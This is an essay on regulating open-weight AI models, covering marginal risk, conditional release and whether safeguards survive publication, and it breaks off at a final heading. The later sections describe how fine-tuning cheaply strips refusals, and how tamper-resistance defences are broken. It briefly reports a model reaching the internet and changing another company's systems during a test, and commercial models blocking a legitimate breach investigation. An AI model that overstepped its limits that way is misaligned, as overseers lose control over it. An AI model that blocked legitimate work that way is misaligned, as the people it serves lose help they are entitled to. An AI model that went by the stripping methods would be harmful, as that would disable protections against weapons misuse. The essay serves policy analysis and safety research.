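A red line for virology is an awkward fit for the general-purpose models that developers publish, which also write code and translate letters. It may be too narrow, since it would allow the release of a model that is poor at virology but excellent at hacking. It may also be too broad, since one dangerous ability would keep the whole model from people who have no interest in viruses. Hendrycks gave the second objection some support when he told Frazier that advanced capabilities are "very tangled up with each other". If skill in virology comes with general scientific ability, a ban on publishing models with expert virology skills will sooner or later become a ban on publishing any frontier model.

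Hendrycks and colleagues would base policy on specific abilities because these are easier to measure than general intelligence. They point out that AI progress is uneven. Models in 2024 could solve complex physics problems but couldn't reliably count the r's in "strawberry". Because there is no single point when a model becomes dangerous in general, they propose tracking three abilities separately: sophisticated cyberattack, expert virology and fully autonomous AI research. If one of these is too narrow, governments can add another.

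They accept that keeping a model's weights closed also restricts its harmless uses. In their view, publishing a model that can create weapons of mass destruction would be irresponsible whatever else it is good for, and customers could still use it through the developer's service. But people whom the developer turns away, such as the Chinese think tank that Anthropic refused, would lose access. Models well below the intended threshold could also be kept closed, because tests can be wrong. Analysts at CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warn that an open model spreads worldwide if it clears a badly drawn line. A regulator that takes this warning seriously will set the line some way below the ability it fears, and so keep closed some models that would have done no harm.

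## The case that open releases should be left out of the rule

Those lost uses are one reason some people oppose any limits on publishing models. They accept that criminals will download open models, but they think governments should respond by making the crimes themselves harder to commit, because limiting releases would burden everyone else and delay criminals only briefly.

Much of the American technology industry agrees. On 24 July 2026 more than 200 companies and groups, including Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI but not Anthropic, signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but they oppose a prohibition. Many of them sell chips, hosting or software that becomes more valuable as open models spread, so they would probably favour open release even if the risks were large.

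### Marginal risk

The main source of the reasoning behind this view is *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). Most of its 25 authors were from universities, but a few worked for companies that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face. The paper defines marginal risk as the risk that open models add beyond that from closed models and older tools such as web search. Marginal risk is broader than marginal uplift, which measures only how much a model helps an attacker, because it also depends on how well everyone else can defend themselves.

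Their method has six steps. Take spear-phishing, in which a criminal sends someone a fraudulent message tailored to them. An analyst would:

1. describe the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have;
2. establish how much of this crime would happen without open models;
3. list the existing defences, such as spam filters;
4. look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences;
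5. ask how easily defenders could adapt, perhaps by using AI themselves;
6. state the assumptions and uncertainties.

The steps on defence matter most to the argument about release. If a filter catches fraudulent messages equally well whether a person or a model wrote them, a model that writes them faster may add little risk. In a summary for Stanford's AI institute, HAI, the authors explain that they looked at the whole path to harm so that protecting the likely targets would also count as a possible response.

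Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six of them incomplete. The biosecurity study, for example, did not establish what people could already do without open models. A language model can give accurate information about pandemic pathogens, but so can the internet. Kapoor and colleagues concluded only that the studies, on their own, did not show that open models had increased the risk, not that the studies were wrong. That was a judgement about the evidence in early 2024, and a lack of evidence doesn't show that the risk is small.

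The method can also count against open models. Kapoor and colleagues applied it to two cases. They judged the marginal risk low for software that finds security flaws automatically, but considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because anyone could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person. They still thought it was too late to withhold the image models, many of which ran on an ordinary laptop or phone. They recommended action against the specially tuned versions and the platforms that spread the pictures.

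Developers have since made some comparisons of this kind. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge. Open models from two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, did about as well, so publishing one more added little to what was already available. But the best models also scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, and a series of releases that each add little can lead to that level.

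R Street Institute's *Model Panic* reports that two cybersecurity firms, Vidoc and Aisle, used older open models to find software flaws, with results comparable to those of Mythos. This suggests that withholding Mythos did not keep the ability to find such flaws from others. However, the firms had an easier task because they searched software in which Mythos had already found flaws.

Most evaluations of open models still do not systematically compare them with existing tools, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026).

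### What people lose when weights stay closed

A hospital or bank can adapt an open model to its confidential records without sending them to another company. Scientists can repeat an experiment on an open model years later, whereas developers regularly retire closed ones. Researchers can also study an open model's internal workings, or run it without safety filters when the filters would spoil the research. Kapoor and colleagues describe these benefits but add that weights alone don't support every kind of research. To trace where a model's biases came from, for example, a researcher needs the training data, which open-weight developers seldom publish.

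Poorer countries have more at stake. Most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to train a frontier model, and many can't afford to depend entirely on closed ones, according to Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*. They can adapt an open model to their own languages and laws. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University hopes that open-source technology will help narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, as he writes in Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*

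Access to a closed model can also end without warning. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards. Three days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic found the order so complicated to follow that it withdrew both from all users, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026). The government later lifted the controls on Fable 5. A foreign company running downloaded weights would have kept its access throughout.

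If every strong model were closed, a few companies would decide what AI may help with, and the American and Chinese governments could decide who may use it. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, complained in July that the leading closed laboratories were "already a duopoly" by revenue and that they wanted the government to eliminate their open competitors (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Xiao Qian shares the worry about concentrated power, which she calls a systemic risk in its own right in *Misuse of Advanced AI by Non-State Actors* (2026), a collection from CISS, her centre at Tsinghua. She would still restrict the release of models that tests show to have dangerous abilities.

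Open weights spread this power only to a limited extent. Few organisations can afford to train a leading model, and publishing the model does not increase the small number of companies that make the chips.

Defenders can lose access too, as Hugging Face found in July after OpenAI's models broke into its systems. Its staff had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. The commercial models they tried first blocked the work because the safeguards couldn't tell an investigator submitting attack code from an attacker, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and did in hours what would usually take days. They ran it on their own machines, so they didn't have to send the records, which contained stolen passwords, to another company.

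Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) uses the case to argue that a closed model's safeguards can harm security. It is a good example because closed models carried out the intrusion, and a ban on publishing weights would have hindered only the investigation. Hugging Face drew a narrower lesson, saying that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models and advising defenders to have their own model ready before an attack. Closed developers could also solve much of the problem by giving verified investigators fuller access.

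### Materials, skill and weak defences

A person with a model also needs materials, practical skill and a poorly defended target to hurt anyone. Qi Haotian, of Peking University, builds on this point in his reply to Chan by listing five factors that together make misuse dangerous: how much AI adds to an attacker's skill, how far automation speeds up and multiplies the harm, how hard the attacker is to trace, whether AI is combined with another sensitive technology such as synthetic biology, and how weak regulation and law enforcement are. He calls this "contextual risk", and governments that look only at what the model can do will miss most of it.

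Qi therefore wants restrictions to be proportionate to the risk. He argues that governments should act against clearly defined dangerous uses and strengthen their institutions and technical safeguards, "rather than imposing broad limitations on capability diffusion", partly because broad limits could widen the gap between countries that have advanced AI and those that don't. But he suggests that both countries adopt guardrails for chemical and biological outputs, and a narrow limit on models with expert virology skills might also be proportionate by his standard if the danger were great enough.

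Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, go further in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They think non-proliferation is a brittle defence for AI because it depends on a single barrier. Nuclear controls work as well as they do because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and open models follow closed ones within months. A government determined to maintain the barrier would have to keep adding restrictions, first on open weights, then on access to closed models, and perhaps on research. Kapoor and Narayanan compare this with the US government's attempt in the 1990s to control encryption software, which went as far as a criminal investigation of a programmer. The government eventually gave up, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

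### A limit that looks like containment

Even a well-designed limit could fail in negotiation. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want Washington to keep open-source policy out of its risk talks with Beijing, along with chip export controls and Chinese access to American models. They wrote in July, two months after Bessent announced the protocol. Almost all Chinese models are open, and Chinese companies publish them so that businesses at home and abroad will build on them. Beijing would see pressure to restrict them as a "backdoor way" of holding back its industry. That suspicion would be understandable, because a ban would block the main way China distributes its models and leave America's closed services untouched. A ban would also contradict the Trump administration's own AI Action Plan, which encourages open models.

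MacCarthy and Schonander would still let experts from both countries discuss how to make open models safer, which they regard as an unsolved technical problem. More generally, they want the two sides to exchange methods for testing models and reducing risks, without either side making its conduct conditional on a concession from the other. Their precedent is the 2024 understanding on human control of nuclear weapons. Both governments already thought human control was sensible, so they only had to negotiate when and how to announce it.

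This argument is about what the talks can achieve, so it would apply even if open weights were very dangerous. MacCarthy and Schonander accept that red lines and release restrictions might come up later, once the two sides trust each other more. An exchange of best practices in the meantime would not oblige either government to act, so it would not by itself satisfy any reading of the rule.

### Screening, patching and policing

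People who would leave publication unrestricted still propose other measures for states. In biology, they would start by having companies that make DNA to order check each order for dangerous sequences. Michael O'Hanlon, who contributed to the same collection as Chan, would also screen people who want to use advanced synthesis equipment. Kapoor and Narayanan would add controls on dangerous materials, and would ask trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help so that governments could find gaps in their defences. These measures work whichever model an attacker uses, and even if the attacker uses none.

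For software, the main task is to fix the flaws that models like Mythos find. The people who do this already struggle to keep up with the reports they receive, according to the Stimson Center. Kapoor and Narayanan want to extend AI-assisted security testing, and rewards for people who report flaws, to schools, hospitals and power grids. They take encouragement from fuzzers, programs that feed software unusual inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale that no human could match, and anyone can download them, yet they became standard tools of defence.

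Policing would depend on better information. Chan proposes that the United States and China share information about people who try to misuse AI, including examples of their prompts and patterns of behaviour. Chinese companies are already working on common standards for sharing such intelligence with each other, according to CISS. With open models there are often no prompts to share, so the police would have to look for other signs, such as suspicious purchases, or get help from companies that rent out processors.

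If these defences worked, they would be enough to satisfy the misuse reading but not the other two, which restrict what people may obtain.

The defences don't yet exist on the scale required. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments would have to pass laws, find money and coordinate many agencies, and that the American government is not good at this. The Stimson Center points out that the Trump administration has proposed cutting $700 million from its cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget.

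### When a model arrives before the defences

A sudden jump in ability could therefore leave defenders unprepared. When Kapoor and colleagues judged in 2024 that the marginal risk from automated flaw-finding was low, they stated that they were assuming better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Mythos has made that assumption much less safe.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, replied to the objection in April, in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*. He notes that people also predicted disaster from open versions of GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023. He writes that closed developers usually reach an ability 6 to 18 months before open ones, which gives defenders time to prepare. He also roughly guesses that running a model as large as Mythos would take 100 or so processors at about $10,000 a day, which would be too expensive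 for most people who could download it.

These points are weaker than they first appear. The UK AI Security Institute estimates a gap of four to seven months for cyber abilities, which is mostly below Lambert's range, and the gap shrank during 2026 (Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*). A cost of $10,000 a day would stop a teenager but not a successful ransomware gang. And defenders get a head start only if a closed model reaches the ability first, because an open model would give it to attackers at the same time.

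Kapoor and Narayanan have a better reply. If a ban delays attackers by only a few months, governments will need the same defences soon afterwards, and a government that relies on the ban may neglect to build them. They still expect a rough transition, and recall that 15-year-olds brought down major shopping sites in the early years of the internet. The argument works well for software, where a few months is enough to repair many flaws, but less well for biology, because an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen its orders, and nobody can recall a pathogen after its release.

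Several advocates of openness therefore accept some delay. Stimson Center accepts that temporarily restricting Mythos may have been right. Kapoor and Narayanan think that testing models before release could, if done well, give defenders more time. Lambert grants that the danger of cyberattacks might make it "morally grey" to publish models above a certain threshold, and he would consider regulating specific abilities if defences proved weak. None of them wants a general ban. But holding back a model until defenders are ready is a way of regulating its release, and a rule that left out open weights completely would not give governments the power to do that.

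## The case for conditional release

A rule could give governments that power and still leave most open releases alone. Under conditional release, developers would go on publishing weights by default, but the developer of a model above a capability threshold could publish its weights only if tests showed that the remaining risk was acceptable. The developer would have to show that such a model is safe enough, whereas anyone who wants to stop the release of a less capable model would have to show that it is dangerous.

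Hendrycks and colleagues want a stricter red line, under which any model that crosses it stays closed. Under conditional release, the developer can wait, help defenders prepare and apply again. Conditional release combines the capability and misuse readings of the proposed rule, since capability tests decide which models need a review, and the state of the world's defences helps decide whether those models are released. It can't satisfy the strict reading, because a model that passed the review would be available to everyone.

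*Beyond the Binary*, by three researchers at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, sets out a scheme of this kind. Most models would stay open. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, credentialed researchers could download it after an identity check, much as they now get medical data from the UK Biobank. Other researchers could experiment with it in a sandbox, a closed environment from which they could not download the weights. A model that no arrangement made safe would stay unpublished. The three researchers admit that the unpublished models might one day include all the strongest ones, leaving most of the world without access to them. They think that might still be the safest course.

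### A worked example

Suppose a company wants to publish the weights of an imaginary model called Heron. Regulators have two sets of 100 test problems, one on laboratory work in virology and one on breaking into practice computer systems. They have set thresholds of 50 and 30 correct answers. Heron's results, all invented, look like this:

| Problems solved | Threshold | Heron, safeguards on | Heron, safeguards removed | Best public model, safeguards removed |
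|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 50 | 4 | 58 | 57 |
| Hacking | 30 | 9 | 40 | 22 |

Testers start with the model as ordinary users would get it. Heron refuses almost every dangerous request, so it solves few of the problems. These refusals can deter people who might misuse a model on impulse but lack the skill or patience to alter it. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, counts that deterrence as a real benefit and weighs it against the nuisance safeguards cause legitimate users. Even this step requires judgement, because a biology teacher and a poisoner may ask the same question in the same words.

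Next the testers try to make Heron as dangerous as they can. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss. OpenAI trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats, with a web browser to help it, and on capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into a practice system to find hidden text. The same training raises Heron's scores to 58 and 40, above both thresholds. The scores depend partly on how hard the testers try. A team with one week and a small budget might have reached only 48 in virology, so the regulators have to decide which attacker the testers should imitate.

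A flat prohibition would end the review there, but under conditional release the testers go on to compare Heron with models that are already public. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the same step for biology. Heron scores one point higher than the best public model in virology and 18 points higher in hacking. Small gains add up over successive releases, although Heron's developer will say that one point is nothing. If the best public model a year ago scored 45, the reviewers must decide whether to compare Heron with that model or with today's best.

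Models that score the same on dangerous tasks may not be equally dangerous. The American company Thinking Machines found that its open-weight model Inkling performed much like other open models on such tasks. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) explains that the company also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities easier to use. It concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk.

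The reviewers can now choose full release, staged release or no release. In a staged release, vetted users get the model first and the developer publishes the weights later or never. Z.ai, for example, limited the first release of GLM-5.3. If Heron had added only one point in hacking as well, the reviewers might have approved full release. It added 18, so a staged release makes more sense, because it gives defenders time to repair the flaws that Heron can find.

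Thinking Machines describes a staged release in which defenders would first use the model through the developer's service to find and patch weaknesses. Some could then fine-tune it on the developer's computers to build tools that detect attacks, while the developer could still monitor them and cut them off. The public would get access later, also under monitoring, so the developer could see how people try to misuse the model before deciding whether to give up control by publishing it.

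Whether the head start helps depends on speed. In Commey's model, defenders must put their protection in place before attackers get a comparable model elsewhere and before the weights become public. Suppose defenders need three months on average and attackers six, in line with the lag in cyber abilities that Hedlin cites. Commey assumes that each side's chance of succeeding in the coming month never changes, however long it has already waited. The probability that defenders are ready in time is then

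P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where μ is the defenders' monthly rate (1/3), λ is the attackers' (1/6) and τ is the number of months before publication. A two-month delay gives 42 per cent and a six-month delay 63 per cent. Even an endless delay gives only 67 per cent, because attackers sometimes find another model first. The calculation ignores leaks from the chosen defenders, which would lower the odds further.

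Delaying release helps less in virology, where defences take longer to build. The reviewers could overlook the one extra point, or they could ask the developer to retrain Heron without certain virology texts, which would be expensive, and submit it for another test. If the retrained model scored 35 with its refusals removed, it would fall below the threshold and qualify for release. Thinking Machines treats this kind of filtering as an open research question, partly because a model that reasons well may work out what the missing texts contained. It also has not settled what evidence should move a model from one stage to the next, or how to measure whether defenders are ready.

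### Testing a model that anyone can alter

Many people think such tests are pointless for open weights, because criminals will strip out the safeguards, sometimes within minutes, and use a different model from the one the developer submitted. In an example from MacCarthy (2026), *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI told a Chinese open model without guardrails that he wanted to start a pandemic and asked how to make poliovirus, and the model answered.

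MacCarthy replies that people can also remove the safeguards of closed models, by fine-tuning them or by training another model on their answers, and that this is no reason to leave safeguards out. The comparison is only partly convincing, since the developer of a closed model can notice such a customer and close the account. His argument is stronger for models that cause trouble without being altered. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet and changed another company's internal systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no sense in testing it less thoroughly just because its weights will be public.

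A more direct answer is to test the stripped model. The objection would defeat a review that considered only Heron's initial scores of 4 and 9, but not one that also considered the stripped model's scores of 58 and 40. OpenAI tested a version of gpt-oss that it had deliberately made dangerous, and that version still did worse than o3, a closed model that the company rated below its "High" level of capability in biology and cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues write that these results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

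Other developers' tests may be less demanding. According to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), DeepSeek turns off its online service's filters when it tests each model it plans to publish. If the model's trained refusals stay in place, this test is much weaker than OpenAI's.

Improvements that people make after release are harder to test for. Suppose a stripped model solves 42 virology problems, below Heron's threshold of 50. If such improvements let it solve five more problems each year, it would cross the threshold within two years. Regulators can allow for this with a safety margin, such as lowering the threshold to 40. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, recommends more cautious thresholds for open models than for closed ones because developers lose most of their controls at release.

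The size of the margin is largely guesswork. DeepSeek requires one for its most capable models, but quantifying it remains a problem for the whole industry, according to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026). A wide margin keeps some harmless models closed, while a narrow one fails if somebody discovers a large improvement.

### When a rival has already published

If another company publishes the weights of a model as good as Heron while the reviewers are still deliberating, holding Heron back would protect almost nobody. If the rival keeps its model closed, withholding Heron could delay defenders longer than attackers, because a criminal gang might steal the rival's weights or buy access through an intermediary, while a volunteer who maintains free software can do neither. Commey warns that this alone doesn't justify publishing Heron, which would also equip opportunists who would never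 have gone to that trouble.

If reviewers always approved a release because a rival had already made one, the least careful developer would set the standard for everyone. In 2025 Anthropic flagged its closed model Opus 4 as a potentially high risk for weapons of mass destruction. *Beyond the Binary* contrasts this with DeepSeek's open model R1, which did better than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure weapons risk, so R1 may have been safer, but the two companies had no common test to compare that risk.

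Under a policy published on 3 December 2026, DeepSeek explicitly ranks each planned model against rivals in four areas: cyberattack, chemical and biological risk, harmful manipulation and loss of control. If the model poses less risk than the strongest open-weight model in an area, DeepSeek may publish it after a standard assessment. If it matches or exceeds that model but falls short of the frontier, DeepSeek must test it without guardrails, analyse how close it comes to unacceptable harm, consider a staged release and get approval from an internal ethics committee. DeepSeek may not publish a model that reaches the frontier unless it can document a safety margin.

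This ranking depends on what other companies do. Whenever any developer publishes a stronger model, more of DeepSeek's models qualify for the lightest treatment, even if nobody has checked that the stronger model was safe. 程 reports that DeepSeek's assessors must record a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one, which is a partial remedy. A fixed threshold would be a firmer remedy, but only if other developers had to respect it too.

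### Who sets the threshold

DeepSeek decides for itself. Its ethics committee has at least seven members from management and the safety, legal, product and other teams, and can invite outside experts. 刘 points out that nobody yet knows whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

*Beyond the Binary* prefers that government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, develop the thresholds with biologists and other specialists. But specialists disagree about the risk, so a regulator's threshold would depend a good deal on whose advice it took. In 2025 the US National Academies and the research organisation RAND both found that AI could not yet create a biological threat without substantial human expertise. The National Academies, which concentrated on specialised design tools, sounded fairly unworried. RAND, which had mainly evaluated general-purpose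 language models, warned that these models were fast approaching expert performance.

Conditional release would also have to apply in both countries, to prevent what Chan calls "safety arbitrage", in which people seek out models from the country with laxer rules. American and Chinese laboratories develop the vast majority of the world's top models, so the two governments could cover most of the problem. Open weights make arbitrage easier, because people anywhere can download a model released under lax rules. Chan's common guidelines would therefore have to cover what a model can do after someone removes its refusals.

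The testing, at least, needs little trust, since each government can download the other's open models, as Loke and Casper point out in The Wire China. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, has already examined DeepSeek's models for unsafe behaviour, and a think tank close to the Chinese government has evaluated 15 leading Chinese open coding models for misuse and other risks. Even after a release, such checks could discourage reviewers from approving dangerous models, since a government that kept doing so would have trouble denying it.

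Loke and Casper also warn that either side may be tempted to use safety standards against the other. Beijing might suspect this of any threshold that bound Chinese developers first. MacCarthy and Schonander would postpone such limits anyway. In the meantime, each government could run its own scheme, and Beijing may introduce "tiered governance" of open weights, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. The two governments would probably find it easier to agree on the tests than on the pass mark. Until they agreed on both, a developer in one country could publish a model that the other would have held back.

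## Whether safeguards survive once weights are public

Under conditional release, a developer whose model scores too high can wait for defenders to prepare or try to change the model so that users cannot access the dangerous ability after publication. If no such change lasts, the developer can only wait, and conditional release becomes little more than a temporary ban on models above the threshold. Most safeguards that researchers have tried fail against a determined user. The most durable one, removing dangerous material from the training data, works much better for biology than for hacking.

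### Why refusals are easy to remove

A model learns biology or programming from the enormous amount of text in its main training. It learns to refuse harmful requests much later, from far fewer examples. This later fine-tuning changes when the model answers but leaves most of what it knows in place. Jain and colleagues (2023) described fine-tuning as adding a thin "wrapper" to abilities that remain underneath, and *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes them to explain why such changes are so easy to reverse. A user can undo the refusals with a little training in the opposite direction, without having to teach the model any biology.

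Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that a small amount of fine-tuning can largely undo a model's safety training. They fine-tuned Meta's open Llama 2 and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, then tested them with 330 harmful instructions. Developers had used thousands or even millions of examples to make such models safe, but ten examples were enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with almost any harmful instruction. OpenAI's fine-tuning service charged less than 20 cents for the training. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened the refusals, though less severely, so a hospital that trains a model on its discharge letters could make it less safe without noticing.

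One of those two models was closed, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) uses this to argue that limits on publishing weights do not address the real weakness, which is fine-tuning. A company that hosts the model can at least inspect the training examples, although Qi and colleagues had similar success with ten examples that contained nothing openly toxic. The company can also run a separate filter over all of the fine-tuned model's output.

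Closed models may depend heavily on those separate filters. In autumn 2026 the nonprofit SecureBio tested OpenAI's closed model GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that an early version rarely refused requests for help with evading screening when the service's biological filters were off, but that every version refused with the full safeguards on. OpenAI then supplied a corrected version that refused even without the filters. If OpenAI had already published the early version's weights, people could have kept using it without any filters. Filters therefore can't justify full release, though they are useful early in a staged release.

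### What removal costs now

The research group FAR.AI reported in *Illusory Safety* (2025) that by early 2025 models had become far more capable but no safer against fine-tuning. Removing safeguards has also remained cheap. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists an older result in which safety training was removed from the largest Llama 2 chat model for under $200. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), which reports on tests by Anthropic, puts the cost of removing the safeguards from GLM-5.3, one of the strongest open models of 2026, at about $1,200. A criminal gang could easily afford either sum, and the higher one doesn't show that safeguards have improved, because the models and methods differ.

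Safeguards can also be removed almost completely. In OpenAI's 2025 tests of gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues reduced the model's refusals of unsafe requests to almost 0 per cent while keeping its general abilities.

Some current models have hardly any safeguards to remove. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and sensitive biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. British and American government testers found that the safeguards of Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop it from taking part in cyberattacks (Callahan, 2026, *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback’*). Moonshot published the weights four days after the testers reported this.

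The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that many users will lack the skill or motive to remove safeguards. But once one person removes them and shares the result, refusals deter only people who don't look for another copy. Wallace and colleagues note that "uncensored" versions of many open models are already public.

### Training a model to resist tampering

In 2024 Tamirisa and colleagues tried to make the safeguard harder to remove. During training, their method repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model, then adjusts the weights so that the simulated attack achieves less. If this works, a real attacker needs much more training to get the same result.

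Later tests weakened the claim. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies which found that the method held up poorly against fine-tuning and made the model less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) adds that this method and a similar one, SEAM, have proved easy to break when attackers make simple changes to their fine-tuning.

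The developer is at a disadvantage because it has to finish its defence before publication. An attacker can then study the published model for as long as necessary and choose an attack that the developer didn't test. Good results against the tested attacks are therefore weak evidence that the defence will withstand others.

Defences have also been hard to compare, because each research team chose its own attacks and its own measure of success. *TamperBench* (2026) calls this a crisis, offers a common set of tests, and applies them to 21 open-weight models using nine kinds of tampering. A regulator would need something like this before giving a developer credit for tamper resistance, though passing would show only that the model withstood nine known kinds of attack.

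### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights by removing documents on sensitive biology from the training text. They trained several models from scratch this way, each with 6.9 billion weights. Their filter flagged documents by searching for terms such as "pathogen". In one version, a small classifier then checked some of the flagged documents and restored those it classified as harmless. The strictest version discarded every flagged document, between 8 and 9 per cent of the total. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation needed for training.

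The filtered models had much less knowledge of the sensitive topics. On questions that couldn't be answered by guessing from a list of options, they did no better than chance. Their general knowledge and common-sense reasoning did not measurably decline.

The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on relevant scientific text. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights in steps, one after each small batch of examples. Earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), more than ten times as long as the best alternatives in the same experiment. Harmless fine-tuning did not bring the knowledge back either, so the filtered models avoid the hospital's problem.

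A single run of ten thousand steps would cost about $50 in computing time, according to an estimate by Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They expect the shortage of suitable text to be the greater obstacle. The collection they used, together with its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to make, and it was a fairly harmless substitute for dangerous material. It is unknown how good an attacker's collection would have to be.

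#### When someone supplies the missing facts

A user can also give the model the missing information along with the question. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the summary that contained the answer. A model connected to a search engine could find much of what the filter had removed.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can search for a fact doesn't gain much by having a model search for it. That is true of a single fact but less convincing for a long project, where a novice may not know what to look for or how to combine the results, and a capable model might work out both. Filtering therefore protects best against misuse of information that is hard to find.

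The researchers tried a second safeguard, circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous material. Models with both safeguards resisted answering even when the prompt contained the answer. But no defence in the experiment withstood fine-tuning combined with information supplied in the prompt.

#### Protein models and public data

Filtering works less well when the missing data is easy to obtain. Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, studied models trained on protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Biologists use such models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. The researchers trained models without viral proteins and compared them with unfiltered models of the same size.

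Filtering the training data mainly weakened predictions about viral proteins, and it had more effect on larger models. In the largest, with 3 billion weights, the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations fell by 0.124 for viral proteins and barely changed for others. But fine-tuning on the withheld sequences restored the lost performance for less than $80 of computing time. Most of the sequences are public, so an attacker would not need to spend much to collect them. This makes filtering a poor reason to consider open releases of such models safe, though AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) reports that developers have sometimes cited it as one.

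Two of the findings are more encouraging. Recovery cost three to six times as much for the model with 3 billion weights as for the one with 650 million, so it might become expensive for much larger models, though the experiment didn't include any. The models also needed data from a particular family of viruses to predict its sequences well, and did not readily learn to do so from other families. Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the most sensitive data as well as filtering it, which would make the filter harder to undo. That can work for new data, but a government can't recall sequences or weights that are already public.

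They measured skill at predicting protein behaviour, which is only a rough guide to whether a model would help anyone cause harm.

#### Making the missing knowledge harder to learn

Perfect filtering ensures that the weights contain nothing learned from the excluded documents, but it doesn't determine how quickly a model can learn the same material later. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) demonstrates this with the models from *Deep Ignorance*. The researchers rewrote the unfiltered model's weights in a different numerical form that produced exactly the same answers. Under attack, the rewritten model recovered more slowly than the filtered one, even though it had lost no knowledge. Slow recovery in a test may therefore partly reflect how the developer stored the weights, which an attacker might be able to change.

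In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to influence later learning directly. They trained models on filtered text and, at intervals, also adjusted the weights to make the models worse at predicting text on the unwanted subject. They used ordinary medicine in place of a dangerous subject. Compared with filtering alone, this method meant that an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text to bring a model with 1 billion weights to the level of an unfiltered one. If the same factor applied to O'Brien's larger models, a $50 attack would cost about $1,000, which is still affordable. But finding 20 times as much suitable text might be difficult, at least for a subject on which little has been published.

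Other researchers concentrate the dangerous knowledge in a small part of the weights, which the developer can remove before publication. Maiwald and colleagues note that one training run can then produce two models, a complete one for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else. This would suit staged release well, but the reduced model would still have to pass the same tests, in which it is fine-tuned or given the missing information.

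### OpenAI's attack on its own model

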